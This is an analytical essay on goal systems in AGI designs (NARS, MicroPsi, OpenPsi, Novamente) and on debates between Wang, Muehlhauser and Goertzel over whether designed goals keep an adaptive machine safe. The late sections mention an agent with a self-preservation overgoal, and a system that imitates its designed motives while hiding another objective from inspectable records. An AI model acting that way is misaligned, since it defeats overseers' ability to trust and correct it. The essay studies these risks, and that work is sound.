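Hahm, Xu and Wang describe two demonstrations, both much simpler than the cases Wang had in mind. In the first, NARS starts with some background knowledge, including that it can jump over obstacles, and a single goal, to touch a finish line. When an obstacle blocks the way, NARS derives the goal of jumping over it, jumps, and continues towards the line.

In the second, NARS controls a car and has two input goals, to drive forward and not to hit pedestrians. The goals are compatible until a pedestrian appears in the road. NARS can then derive the goals of braking and not driving, each with a frequency of 1, a confidence of 0.9 and a d of 0.95. Together they lead the car to brake and inhibit it from driving on.

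These examples show how backward inference can produce a suitable new goal during a task, and how desire-values can settle a conflict that arises only in certain situations. They don't show goal alienation, because each derived goal serves its parent goal. The jump helps the system reach the finish line, and braking protects the pedestrian. The system had only a few operations to choose from and received the relevant knowledge in advance. Hahm and colleagues give no success rates for either task and no comparison with another system.

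### Goals of avoidance

The second of the car's goals is something to avoid. NARS researchers have usually written "avoid G" as the goal of bringing about not-G, which causes trouble. In *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, Bowen Xu (2026), who co-wrote the 2021 paper, considers a system that is supposed to avoid getting hurt. It believes, with a frequency of 0.9, that pressing a button is followed by not being hurt. It also believes, with a frequency of 0.7, that pressing the button while a light is on is followed by being hurt. A sensible system would leave the button alone. But if not being hurt is a goal like any other, pressing the button looks like a means to it. By the deduction formula, the goal of pressing has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of about 0.88, so d is about 0.85. With a threshold of 0.8, the system presses the button for no good reason, and it may do so even when the light is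 on.

The same problem could affect the car. Driving is nearly always followed by not hitting a pedestrian, so the goal of not hitting pedestrians would itself count in favour of driving.

Xu's solution is to give NARS anti-goals, which are events to avoid. If A leads to such an event, the system derives an anti-goal for A, which suppresses A. The system acts to prevent an event only if it has learned a contrast, such as that hurt follows if the button is not pressed, but not if it is pressed.

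Xu tested this on a small program with one button. The program tried pressing and not pressing for 80 cycles, and then its derived goals and anti-goals controlled the button for another 80. In separate runs, it learned to press for food, to leave the button alone when pressing led to hurt, to press when that prevented hurt, and to leave the button alone when pressing would have deprived it of food. These tests confirm that the new rules work in the simplest cases. Xu leaves the question of how a system first acquires its motives for future research.

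Xu also contrasts NARS with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that bring it more reward. Such a program usually takes the action with the highest expected return, even if every available action is expected to do harm. NARS does nothing unless some operation has enough support. This makes it less like a maximiser, though it will still act once enough evidence accumulates.

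According to Xu, Wang's book *Non-Axiomatic Logic*, whose second edition appeared in 2025, doesn't specify exactly how to calculate the desire-values of derived goals, and the formulas in existing programs may not be well justified. An older formula calculates the new confidence by multiplying only the two confidences. It gives the same answer as the deduction formula when both frequencies are 1, as in the blinds example, but can differ otherwise.

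Anti-goals would let the robot in the hot office correct itself. Suppose a user tells it in August to avoid overheating the room, with the usual confidence of 0.9, and it has one unit of evidence that opening the blinds overheats the room. It derives an anti-goal for opening the blinds, with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.45. On Xu's definitions, this equals 0.82 units of evidence against the goal of opening them, compared with the 1.64 units already in its favour. The frequency of that goal falls to 0.67, and although its confidence rises to 0.71, d drops to 0.62 and the goal becomes dormant again. The robot stops opening the blinds because of the new instruction and what it has learned about the sun, even if it has completely forgotten the original goal of keeping the room comfortable.

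## Wang's argument that no designed goal system can make an adaptive machine safe

Designers can't make a robot safe just by choosing its first goals well if it can go on opening the blinds after it has forgotten why. Wang argued for this conclusion twice in 2012. In April he defended it in the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, where Muehlhauser wanted researchers to speed up work on AI safety and slow down work on AI capabilities. In December, at the AGI-12 conference in Oxford, he presented *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, which disputes Yudkowsky's 2008 assumption that a true AI might remain "knowably stable" in its goals even after modifying itself many times.

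The argument has four steps:

1. An intelligent machine has to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources.
2. It derives new goals from beliefs that may be wrong, so these goals need not agree with the ones its designers gave it.
3. The derived goals often control what it does.
4. Designers therefore can't make it safe by designing its input goals.

### Scarce resources and fallible beliefs

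The first step depends partly on how Wang defines intelligence. He told Muehlhauser that AIXI, Hutter's idealised learner, isn't intelligent at all because it doesn't work under AIKR, and that conclusions about such systems hardly apply to NARS. Muehlhauser answered that he and his co-author Anna Salamon used a broader definition, under which a system is intelligent if it can use resources efficiently to optimise the world according to its preferences. This definition covered systems like AIXI as well as systems like NARS.

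A machine could be dangerous whether or not Wang would call it intelligent. But AIKR is a fair description of real machines, even if one rejects it as part of a definition of intelligence, because any machine that someone builds will have finite memory and speed and will face situations nobody foresaw.

Its implications are less clear. A machine that is short of resources has to neglect something, but that doesn't have to be its input goals. If it can store a billion statements, it can easily keep a page of input goals permanently. The hard part is checking everything it does against that page. Input goals fade in NARS because its designers let the priority of goals decay like that of any other item, and a different design under AIKR could protect them.

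In the second step, Wang is right that a derived goal can conflict with the goal it was meant to serve. Suppose a machine has the goal of keeping the fish in a lake healthy, and it believes that fertiliser will help by feeding the plants the fish eat. It adds fertiliser, algae spread, and the fish run short of oxygen. Any planner with imperfect knowledge will sometimes make such a mistake. But an ordinary planner would stop adding fertiliser once it learned about the algae, because the fertiliser was only a means of keeping the fish healthy. The conflict lasts only if the derived goal has become independent of the original one, so this step of Wang's argument depends on goal alienation as well as error.

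In his AGI-12 paper, *[link] Pei Wang* (2012), Wang wrote that an AGI "should" maintain a goal structure in which derived goals may be inconsistent with input goals. A commenter on the forum LessWrong asked whether he thought inconsistency was unavoidable or desirable. His wording blurs this, but he recommends that a system hold several separately specified goals. He accepts inconsistency as a drawback, since nobody can rule it out except in highly simplified situations.

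The other doubt was about Wang's claim that some of an AGI's goals will be vague and only partly achievable. A commenter objected that a goal with a formal definition is precise, and the vagueness lies in how we match it to our own higher-level descriptions. This is right about the code, since a goal in NARS is a statement with two numbers attached, and the program processes it precisely. But what the machine does about "the room is comfortable" depends on its beliefs about what makes a room comfortable. Those beliefs change, so its behaviour can change even when the statement stays the same. Bostrom notes a related problem for agents with explicit utility functions, which may have to translate their goals into new terms when they revise their basic picture of the world. In any case, Wang's argument would work just as well if every goal were precise.

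### Which goals control the machine

Third, Wang distinguishes the few goals that influence a decision at a given moment from the many that are dormant. A dormant goal may matter more over the machine's lifetime, but he thinks anyone trying to predict or explain the machine's behaviour has to look at the active ones. Some of these may depend so much on the machine's experience that only the machine could fairly take the credit or blame for them.

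Derived goals control the moment-to-moment behaviour of almost anything that plans. A surgeon closing a wound concentrates on her stitches, but she is stitching because she wants the patient to recover. Yudkowsky's machine would also spend nearly all its time on subgoals. Wang's argument therefore depends on derived goals controlling behaviour when they conflict with the input goals, not just most of the time, and he gives no estimate of how often that would happen.

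Wang is also inconsistent about whether a machine's goals would settle. In the AGI-12 paper, he says that the goals as a whole never converge to a stable state. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he allows that a system may eventually form a relatively stable set of long-term goals, which becomes part of its personality. He expects the system to favour goals that fit together and penalise those that deviate. If goals settle in this way, designers have a more stable target than his argument suggests, although the result would still depend on the machine's experience.

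### The reply from final goals

Muehlhauser agreed that an AGI's instrumental goals, which it pursues only as means to other goals, would change with experience. But he thought an advanced AGI would have reason to preserve its final goals, and he cited Bostrom's argument about goal-content integrity.

Several commenters on the dialogue concluded that Wang had missed the distinction between means and ends. On this view, Wang's examples of changing goals may only be examples of changing plans. One commenter imagined someone who gives up a PhD to teach surfing. The student's goal has changed, but both goals may have been ways of being happy.

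Another commenter illustrated the reply with numbers. A machine that values only paperclips is considering whether to value stored energy instead. It expects 10³² paperclips if it keeps its present utility function, and 10³⁰ paperclips plus 10³⁰ megajoules of stored energy if it switches. Its present function gives the energy no value, so switching scores only a hundredth as high as staying the same. Someone objected that the switch would score highly under the new function. That is true, but the machine makes the decision with its present function.

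The reasoning is valid for a machine that judges everything by one standard and changes that standard only by deciding to, but it doesn't establish whether anyone can build such a machine. Bostrom himself says we can predict that a machine will pursue a particular goal if its designers can engineer a goal system that stably pursues it.

Wang ended the exchange the next day, saying that both sides had made their beliefs clear, and he never replied directly about final goals. His closest answer is in the AGI-12 paper, where he says that a machine with limited resources can't accurately predict the consequences of its actions, including changes to its own code. A machine trying to keep its goals might therefore change them by accident.

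How much this matters depends on the error rate. Suppose a machine modifies itself 1,000 times, and each modification has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting its goals without being noticed. The chance that its goals survive is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the risk per modification is one in a million, the chance is 99.9 per cent. Wang has shown that the risk can't be assumed to be zero, which is a problem for anyone who wants certainty, but he hasn't shown that it must be large. Yudkowsky had said only that an AI *might* remain stable.

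### Whether NARS has final goals

Calling a goal "input" describes where it came from, whereas calling it "final" describes why the agent wants it. Input goals in NARS are therefore not necessarily final goals, though they are the obvious candidates because the system didn't derive them from anything. A commenter on the dialogue noticed that Wang's distinction between original and derivative goals wasn't quite the same as the distinction between ends and means. In NARS, the derived goal of opening the blinds can persist after the original goal of keeping the office comfortable has vanished.

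D, the desired state that desire-values refer to, can't serve as a final goal either, because it only stands for the current goals. NARS has many goals, and each can persist without support from another. But NARS can revise or forget any of them, so if they count as final goals, they do so only temporarily.

It is unfair to say that Wang simply missed the distinction between means and ends, because his account of goal alienation, in which a means turns into an end, depends on it. He denies that a goal has to remain one or the other. Still, in the dialogue he mostly wrote about "initial" goals and said that the goals a machine actively pursues change constantly. He didn't say that some of the new goals would be ends, so Muehlhauser naturally took him to be talking about means.

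NARS could have a reason to protect its goals if it could represent them. If it has a goal G and believes that keeping G active leads to achieving G, backward inference gives it the goal of keeping G active. But this would be another derived goal. If G had a confidence of 0.9 and the belief rested on a single unit of evidence, the new goal's expected desirability would be 0.725, the same as that of the first goal of opening the blinds, so it would stay dormant with a threshold of 0.8. Even if it became active, it could fade. NARS could also protect an alienated goal in the same way as an input goal, so the robot might learn to protect its habit of opening the blinds.

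### Whether a more capable machine would repair its goals

A machine with more memory could keep better records of why it adopted its goals. With more accurate beliefs, it would choose fewer actions that defeated the goals they were meant to serve. It might also notice that some of its goals were using up resources but no longer served any purpose. This suggests that alienation could be a fault of fairly limited minds, and that a superintelligence would correct it.

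Wang replies that more computing power and experience don't make a machine omniscient. A more capable machine will also take on harder problems, form more goals and draw longer chains of inference, so it could remain short of resources however much it had. That is plausible for its work as a whole, but less convincing for keeping track of its most important goals, which might take up a shrinking share of its memory.

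A more serious difficulty is that the machine needs a motive to make the repair. An alienated goal is a mistake by the standard of its parent goal, but if the machine has forgotten the parent or now gives it less weight, correcting the mistake may serve none of its present goals. Allport's wealthy banker doesn't stop longing for the sea when someone reminds him that he first went there to earn a living. Foresight doesn't always prevent such changes either. Bostrom mentions people who decide to have a child expecting to come to value it for its own sake, even if they don't particularly like children beforehand.

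So it matters when the machine becomes able to examine its own goals. If its input goals are still strong then, it may restore the link between means and ends and protect that link. If its goals have already drifted, the same abilities may make the drifted goals permanent. Muehlhauser's argument would then apply to the machine, but it would be preserving goals its designers hadn't chosen.

A designer could also give the machine goals for managing changes to its own goal system. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposes two sets of these "metagoals". One set is meant to keep the machine's goals stable while leaving it reasonably free to modify itself, and the other is meant to control how fast its goals evolve. Wang treats goal change as something designers have to accept, whereas Goertzel hopes they can regulate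 it.

### Harm from ignorance

Wang had a separate objection that doesn't depend on goals changing at all. Even if people agreed on the right goals and found a way to enforce them, he told Muehlhauser, a machine could still cause damage "simply because of its ignorance in a novel situation". The machine looking after the lake wanted exactly what its designers wanted, and it killed the fish anyway. (Wang also doubted that people would ever agree on the goals. Muehlhauser's suggestion was to work out what they would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be.)

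One commenter accused Wang of confusing mistaken beliefs with bad goals. The commenter wrote that Friendly AI was never supposed to make a machine infallible, and that it would be odd to expect many disasters from a machine that wanted the best for us and understood what that was. But Wang hadn't confused the two, since he listed ignorance separately from goal change, and he is right that good goals aren't enough for safety.

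Harm from mistakes and harm from wrong goals call for different remedies. A well-meaning machine that has made a mistake has reason to accept correction, and it should make fewer mistakes as it learns. But more knowledge makes a machine with the wrong goals more dangerous. Muehlhauser's example was a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to play through Super Mario Bros within 30 minutes. The more it knows, the more confident we can be that it will succeed, whatever that does to everyone else. This is a good reason for Friendly AI researchers to concentrate on goals, provided a powerful machine doesn't make an irreversible mistake while it is still learning.

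### Guarantees and the likelihood of harm

Wang told Muehlhauser that even logic and probability theory couldn't guarantee an AI's safety under the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources (AIKR), because they can be used to prove theorems but not how a machine will behave in the world. Muehlhauser hardly disputed this. He said Friendly AI might be incoherent and looked impossible at the time, but might still be the only way to secure a desirable future.

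Harm may be unlikely even when safety can't be guaranteed. Engineers can't prove that a bridge will never fall, but they can make a collapse very unlikely. Careful design of the input goals might remove most of the risk from an AI in the same way. Wang accepted that initial goals matter, and he denied that alienation means AI will eventually be out of control, since an alienated goal still comes from an earlier goal and a belief. Yet he wrote that his analysis made many earlier proposals "mostly irrelevant to AI ethics". That follows only if input goals have little lasting influence, and he gave no evidence of how much they have.

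Some LessWrong readers thought that if Wang was right, people should be even more eager to stop AGI research. Wang had compared making a safe AI to making sure that a baby never grows up to be a criminal. One reader answered that we are terrible at educating children, and that a machine would lack the drives and physical limits that make most people predictable. Another pointed out that children on average grow up to be average people. A third then asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power.

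Wang thought that nobody had the evidence to ask others to slow down, and that people couldn't learn to make AGI safe before they knew how to build it. Muehlhauser asked whether he would also support research into making an altered H5N1 bird flu virus even deadlier, on the ground that safety comes from more research. Wang didn't address the comparison, but a reader defended him, saying that scientists already knew a good deal about flu and that a fairer comparison would be telling Dmitri Ivanovsky in 1892 not to study viruses until he knew it was safe. The reader's argument works for a field whose experiments can't yet do much damage, but it becomes weaker as the machines become more powerful, and on Wang's account no later discovery will guarantee their safety.

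Goal drift could in principle make a machine safer or more dangerous. But if only a small share of possible goals are safe for humans, drift would be more likely to make a safe machine dangerous than to make a dangerous one safe, because there are many more unsafe goals to drift toward.

How far a machine drifts from its original goals would depend partly on whether anything keeps renewing them. One commenter observed that education never makes people as self-sacrificing as worker ants, because the instinct for self-preservation remains. He or she asked why designers couldn't wire an attitude into a machine even more firmly. Wang himself gives biological drives as an example of goals that return periodically. Hunger, for instance, keeps returning whatever new goals a person acquires.

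## Needs and urges in Psi theory and MicroPsi

The psychologist Dietrich Dörner of the University of Bamberg set out Psi theory in a 1999 book. Every motive in the theory works much like hunger, in that the mind has a small set of built-in needs and everything it tries to do serves at least one of them. In *PSI*, Dörner and Güss (2013) describe five basic human needs, which people satisfy through perception, memory, planning and action.

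Joscha Bach began turning Psi theory into software in 2003. His program, MicroPsi, ran agents that explored virtual worlds, and he also used it to control robots. A second version, begun in 2012, can run agents in the game Minecraft. A MicroPsi agent, like NARS, starts without goals and acquires them through experience, but unlike NARS it has permanent needs underlying those goals. *Modeling Motivation in MicroPsi 2* (Bach, 2015) explains that an agent's thinking can change its goals and priorities but can't directly change its needs.

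### Demands and urges

Bach calls a built-in need a demand. Each demand d has a current value c and a target value v, at which the agent is fully satisfied. When the two differ, the body or program first tries to correct the difference automatically, as people do by sweating. If that fails, the agent receives an urge, a signal whose strength is the distance from the target:

urge_d = |v_d − c_d|

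The urgency of the demand compares this distance with the distance from the target to a critical value, v₀, at which the system may stop functioning:

urgency_d = |v_d − c_d| / |v_d − v₀|

Suppose an agent's temperature should be 37 degrees, has risen to 39, and would destroy the agent at 42. The urge is 2 and the urgency is 2/5, or 0.4.

To compare urges, the agent multiplies each by a weight for the demand's importance. Three more parameters govern how a demand's value changes. Gain is how much a success restores the value, loss is how much a setback reduces it, and decay is how fast it drifts from its target when the agent does nothing about it, so no demand stays satisfied for long.

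The demands fall into three groups. The physiological demands include food, water, rest and freedom from injury. Bach leaves survival off the list because he regards it as an abstract concept (*Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits*, 2012). An agent that eats, drinks and avoids injury will usually survive without trying to.

The main social demand is affiliation, the need for acceptance by others, which smiles and praise satisfy and frowns frustrate. Other social demands are nurturing, which an agent satisfies by making someone else better off, and dominance, the need to rise in a hierarchy. The cognitive demands are for competence, for certainty about the world, and for aesthetics, which includes finding neater ways to represent what one knows. All the demands operate on the same level, so a person doesn't have to be well fed before caring about friends,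 and may go hungry for a friend's sake.

Bach uses the parameters to model personality. An agent with high loss and decay for competence and certainty takes failure badly and constantly needs new successes. He compares this pattern to neuroticism. He also suggests that psychopathy may result from having no need for nurturing. A designer who left that need out, or gave it too little weight, could therefore produce an unpleasant machine without giving it a bad goal.

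### How a situation becomes a goal

A newly built agent that needs water has an urge but doesn't know that a stream would help. It learns this from signals of pleasure or displeasure, which it gets when the demand for water moves towards or away from its target. When the agent happens to drink at a stream and gets a pleasure signal, MicroPsi strengthens a link between the urge for water and the situation at the stream. It also strengthens the links between that situation and the ones that led up to it, so the agent gradually learns a route.

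The stream is now an appetitive goal, meaning one that satisfies an urge. A situation that caused displeasure becomes an aversive goal, which the agent tries to avoid. Bach uses the word "motive" for an urge together with a goal. The next time the agent is thirsty, activation spreads along the learned links and brings streams to its attention.

Pleasure therefore depends on a change in the demand, and an agent whose demands are all at their targets receives none. MicroPsi agents act on their urges and use pleasure signals for learning, not as a goal. An agent that tried to maximize its pleasure might go hungry on purpose so that it could enjoy eating.

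A learned goal can outlast its usefulness, for example if the stream dries up. An agent that goes there stays thirsty and lowers its estimate of how well the plan works. Because its demand for water remains, it looks elsewhere. In NARS, by contrast, the office robot could keep opening the blinds after forgetting why. MicroPsi agents may also form bad habits, but the demands behind those habits keep returning.

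### Choosing between motives

When a new urge appears, the agent takes any easy chance to satisfy it. Otherwise it tries to suppress the urge by subtracting a selection threshold from its strength, which protects whatever the agent is already doing. If the urge is still stronger than the current one, the agent looks for a known sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and if it can't find one, it tries to construct a plan. If planning fails, the agent gives up on the urge for the moment, but its need to explore increases.

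A successful plan gives the agent a motive it can compare with others. Bach describes the comparison in words, which amount to this formula:

strength = expected reward × urgency × chance of success / cost

The agent acts on the strongest motive, which Bach calls its intention. It estimates the chance of success by adding its past success at the task to its general competence. The sum can exceed 1, so it is a rule of thumb rather than a true probability.

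For example, a simulated animal might have two demands, food and certainty. Each has a target of 1 and a critical value of 0, so its urgency is 1 minus its current value. The animal can eat at a berry bush, with a 0.8 chance of success, or explore a cave, with a 0.9 chance. To keep the arithmetic simple, the reward and the cost are always 1, and a fixed threshold of 0.1 is subtracted from the strength of any motive that competes with the current one. Both demands lose 0.05 at each step. The animal succeeds every time, and each success adds 0.3 to the demand it serves.

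| Step | Food | Certainty | Strength of eating | Strength of exploring | Exploring, less threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.36 | no current motive | Eat |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.405 | 0.305 | Eat |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Explore |

At the first step, the animal is hungry, so it eats. At the second, its urge to explore is slightly stronger than its hunger, but the threshold keeps it at the bush. At the third, it is still a little hungry, but its curiosity is strong enough to overcome the threshold, so it leaves for the cave. It switches without anyone changing its goals or telling it that it has eaten enough.

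Without the threshold, the animal would have left the cave for the bush at the second step, because one success in the cave would have put its food at 0.5 and its certainty at 0.8. Bach included the threshold to prevent this kind of oscillation.

### Modulators

The demands also affect how the agent thinks. MicroPsi has six modulators, which are settings that apply to all of its perception and planning. They include the selection threshold, arousal and the resolution level. Arousal rises with the strength and urgency of all the demands and makes the agent react faster and more forcefully. The resolution level controls how much detail the agent considers. It rises with the strength of the current motive but falls with its urgency, so an agent about to die of thirst settles for a rougher answer than one with an equally strong but less urgent motive.

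The securing rate determines how often the agent checks its surroundings. Valence sums up how well things are going, and the last modulator sets how readily the agent confronts an obstacle rather than backing away. Bach treats emotions as typical combinations of these settings, sometimes directed at an object. Anger, for example, combines high arousal and aggression with a negative reaction to someone who has blocked a goal. Bach wanted to explain what an emotion does inside an agent, and he complained in *A Framework for Emergent Emotions, Based on Motivation and Cognitive Modulators* (2012) that older models had largely neglected this.

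Modulators make an agent's behaviour harder to predict from its goals alone. Two agents with the same goals and knowledge may choose different plans because one is in a hurry and has considered fewer options.

### Whether this is a utility function

MicroPsi has fixed targets, weights and a formula for comparing motives, which looks a lot like a utility function. An obvious candidate is the weighted sum of the distances from the targets, with a minus sign so that smaller distances score higher:

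U = −Σ w_d × |v_d − c_d|

With weights of 1, the animal's score rises from −1.1 at the first step to −0.9 and then −0.7. The function works well as a description of what the animal's behaviour achieves.

This function does worse at predicting the animal's choices. Eating and exploring reduce the distance equally when they succeed, but exploring succeeds more often. An agent that looked one step ahead and maximised this function would therefore have explored first, even though it was much hungrier than it was curious. The animal chose to eat because MicroPsi's formula multiplies by urgency.

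Squaring the distances fixes this, since closing a large gap then counts for more than closing a small one. The new function correctly predicts eating at the first step and exploring at the third. At the second it predicts exploring, but the animal keeps eating because of the threshold. No function of the two values alone could predict the animal's choice in general, since an animal that began the day with both values at 0.55 would explore, while one that was already eating at those values would keep eating. An observer could still make the function fit by adding a penalty for changing tasks.

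The agent also differs in how it treats costs, because Bach's formula divides reward by cost. Suppose two plans are equally urgent and certain to succeed. One brings a reward of 2 at a cost of 1, and the other brings 9 at a cost of 6, in the same units. The agent would prefer the first plan, which has a ratio of 2 compared with 1.5 for the second. An agent that subtracted cost from reward would prefer the second plan, which has a net reward of 3 compared with 1 for the first.

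MicroPsi uses memory and planning to keep several needs near fixed targets. It has no explicit utility function, because it scores motives one at a time and never assigns a number to an outcome as a whole. But a utility function fitted to its behavior describes it fairly well, and probably better than one would describe NARS, because MicroPsi's targets don't change.

An engineer could also program a machine to choose the act with the highest expected score on the squared-distance function. That machine would have an explicit utility function but would still seek only enough food. Whether a machine has a utility function is a separate question from whether its needs can be satisfied, and the second matters more for how much it will try to take.

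### What satiation changes

A machine that values only paperclips, and values each one equally, always has a reason to make another. A demand with a target gives an agent no such reason once the target is met. An animal that is full gains nothing from another berry, and if the demand also has an upper limit, overeating leaves it worse off. If all an agent's demands were like this and easy to meet, it would have little use for resources from the rest of the solar system.

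Decay complicates this picture, because an animal that is full today will be hungry again tomorrow. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to store food and guard it. MicroPsi, as Bach describes it, starts planning for a demand only when the urge is active, so it has less reason to hoard. A more far-sighted agent with the same demands might hoard a great deal and keep trying to make its supply more secure, much as Bostrom's machine kept checking that it had 32 paperclips.

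The cognitive demands are more worrying. Competence has a target like any other demand, but one form of it rewards the agent for affecting its environment, with larger rewards for larger effects. General competence measures the agent's ability to satisfy all its needs. Omohundro expected machines to seek abilities because they are useful for almost any goal, but a MicroPsi agent wants them even when it has no particular use for them.

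The demand for certainty can be just as open-ended. Confirming an expectation satisfies it, but unfamiliar things frustrate it, and an exploring agent meets them all the time. Bach acknowledges that many needs may never be fully satisfied. Targets limit an agent when it can reach and hold them, so a target of perfect certainty would limit it very little.

The same demands can also make an agent less effective. Bach points out that an agent that has failed at a hard task may restore its sense of competence by picking an easy one, and he thinks this may help explain procrastination. Such an agent would be unreliable at hard tasks, whether it was trying to take over the world or assist a user.

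Bach was disagreeing with other designers of minds, and he did not present any of this as a criticism of Friendly AI. His 2012 paper on personality and his 2015 paper on MicroPsi 2 contain no argument about whether such an agent would be safe. According to AGI-15's *Schedule*, he gave the 2015 paper in a session called "Motivation and Safety", where it won a prize for the best AGI paper, but its subject is motivation. In his lecture slides *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture*, Bach (2016) complained that classical cognitive architectures tend to treat thinking as isolated problem-solving. He proposed that human minds evolved to solve a very specific class of control problems and that general intelligence was a by-product. This conflicts with the picture of a mind built around one final goal, but it is a claim about how human minds evolved, and engineers might still build other kinds.

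### Tests and later versions

Psychologists and programmers have used the theory more than they have tested it. In 2012, Bach said that his personality model was limited to simple simulations with several agents, and he planned to compare agents with people on well-defined problems. By 2015 he was applying the theory to people playing computer games, but his agents still lacked the full set of demands. Neither paper gives results showing whether the agents behave like people or cope better than agents with a single goal. *Towards motivated agents*, a thesis at Utrecht University, implemented the motivation theory in a Minecraft agent to develop and test it further.

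Goertzel's group adapted the theory for OpenCog, whose wider goal system also draws on other ideas. In *Dynamics of a computational affective model inspired by Dörner's PSI theory*, Cai, Goertzel and colleagues (2012) created OpenPsi by formalising part of Dörner's account and borrowing techniques from MicroPsi. In *OpenPsi*, Cai, Goertzel and colleagues (2013) used it to control a virtual robot in a game.

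In *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, Mikeda and Goertzel (2026) build on this work by proposing an agent with conversational needs instead of bodily ones. These include competence, certainty, affiliation, nurturing and legitimacy (staying within ethical and safety limits). The agent tries to keep each need within an acceptable range. They explicitly don't want it to maximise nurturing for ever "like some pathological caretaker". As in MicroPsi, the strength of an urge depends on a weight and on how far the need is from its target, but here a large gap can produce a disproportionately strong urge.

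The agent chooses among actions such as asking a question, offering sympathy or staying silent. When a matter is pressing, it leans towards whatever serves the most urgent demand. When it has time, it relies more on a score that takes all its goals into account:

Score(a) = Σ_i w_i × (Π_j C_ij(a))^(1/p_i) × Π_k (1 − D_ik(a))

For each goal i, the C terms are considerations in favour of the action a, p_i is the number of considerations, and the D terms are objections. The middle part of the formula is a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when the considerations are unequal. Two considerations of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. An objection of 1 reduces the whole term for that goal to zero.

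Mikeda and Goertzel say this lets strong objections veto an action, especially on grounds of legitimacy or safety. But as written, it lets an objection cancel only the term for its own goal. Suppose nurturing and legitimacy each have a weight of 1. A reply that scores 0.9 for nurturing but meets an absolute objection under legitimacy gets 0.9 in total. A harmless reply that scores 0.4 on both gets 0.8 and loses. To create a real veto, the designers would have to enter the objection under every goal or rule the action out beforehand.

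This design is closer to an explicit utility function than Bach's, because it adds up scores for all the goals and favours the action with the highest total. The agent wants only enough of each thing, but it still maximises how well it balances them. It also has two "overgoals" above the ordinary goals. One pulls it towards self-preservation, a motive Bach left out, and a stable identity, and the other towards exploration and growth.

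Mikeda and Goertzel describe their work as a synthesis rather than a complete implemented system, so nobody yet knows how well the balance would hold. They also raise a safety problem that Bach's papers don't discuss. A system might learn to imitate the motives its designers gave it while pursuing something else. They propose keeping inspectable records of the agent's needs and actions. These would help if the recorded needs controlled the agent's behaviour, but a hidden objective might not appear in the records.

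## Goals and attention in Novamente and OpenCog

Goertzel's later designs borrowed needs and urges from Psi theory, but he began with a looser system. Novamente, the forerunner of OpenCog that he was building in 2002, kept its goals as nodes in the same network as its beliefs and concepts, and no goal ranked permanently above the rest. After Yudkowsky asked him to write about this goal system, Goertzel posted a draft book section, *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002), that March to SL4, a futurist mailing list on which both men wrote. He described how Novamente could imitate a Friendly AI and why he doubted that the result would stay Friendly.

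### Friendliness as one node among many

Designers could approximate Yudkowsky's hierarchy just by adjusting Novamente's settings. They would continually add activation to a node called MaximizeFriendliness, so that the system kept working on it. They would also bias the system toward forming links that represent its other goals as subgoals of MaximizeFriendliness. A goal of learning chemistry, for example, might get such a link because chemistry helps people make medicines.

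The resemblance is only partial. In Yudkowsky's design, learning chemistry has value only if it serves Friendliness. In Novamente, the system may have the goal of learning chemistry before linking it to Friendliness, and the goal can stay active even if the link is weak. Encouraging the system to form links may also produce unjustified ones, as when someone who wants a sports car convinces themselves that it would be good for the family.

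### Error and drift

A machine that modifies itself in order to stay Friendly might make a small mistake that leaves it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. It would then use that worse judgement to plan its next modification. Goertzel had no figures, but he thought such a mistake was almost inevitable at some point, and he worried that later ones would build on it. Yudkowsky, who had no figures either, believed, as Goertzel understood him, that a machine clever enough for sophisticated self-modification would make too few errors for its notion of Friendliness to degenerate.

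How far a machine's idea of Friendliness would drift depends on whether its mistakes point the same way and whether anything corrects them. A weak but constant correction can matter more than a low error rate. Suppose a machine modifies itself 10,000 times, and each modification moves its idea of Friendliness by one unit. If the directions are random, the moves largely cancel out, and the idea typically ends up about √10,000 = 100 units from where it started. If they are all the same, it ends up 10,000 units away. But if something removes 1 per cent of the accumulated error at each step, even moves in a single direction can't take it beyond about 100 units, because at that distance each correction removes as much error as the next modification adds.

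Goertzel also thought the machine's concept of Friendliness could drift without any identifiable error. One might try to prevent this by giving the machine a second goal of never letting that concept change substantially. He expected this to be extremely hard, because each concept in Novamente gets its meaning from its relations to a huge number of others. For example, if a machine revised its concept of a person to include detailed simulations of people, its Friendliness node would stay the same, but the machine would have billions of new people to be Friendly to.

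Some changes of this kind are improvements. A machine that learns of a drug's side effects should revise its judgment of whether handing out the drug is Friendly. So a designer can't freeze the whole network, and has to distinguish learning from drift. Yudkowsky's machine treats its programmers' description of Friendliness as evidence and can use it to correct errors, but only as long as it can still interpret that description correctly.

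Goertzel suggested that an evolving Novamente might hold on to a human idea of Friendliness if it kept dealing with friendly humans, because people who talk to one another a lot tend to keep the same definitions of things. He did not consider this a solution. Shared definitions also depend on each side influencing the other, and a machine much more intelligent than its companions might change their idea of Friendliness more than they changed its own.

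Goertzel was still working on the problem six years later. *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (2008), a blog post, calls it "goal drift": an AGI starts with one top-level goal and gradually ends up with different ones through unintended effects of rewriting its code. He wrote that he had found some new ways of thinking about the question but certainly hadn't answered it.

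### The dual network

In a May 2002 essay on AI morality, Goertzel (2002) objected to both the structure and the stability of Yudkowsky's goal system. He believed that minds tend to organise themselves into what he called a dual network, in which a hierarchy overlaps with a web of sideways connections. In this hierarchy, more abstract elements sit higher up, and the part of a mind that handles an abstract concept has a good deal of control over the parts that handle its special cases.

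On this view, a very general value such as creating new patterns belongs near the top of a goal system, and being good to humans belongs lower down. Yudkowsky instead put a concrete value at the top and derived more general ones from it. Goertzel expected self-modification to soon turn any such system into a dual network, completely upending its values. He also thought that Friendliness to humans would be an unnatural chief value for a mind very unlike ours. He estimated that the chance of failure was extremely high, but admitted that nobody had a theory for calculating it and that the dual network was only a hypothesis.

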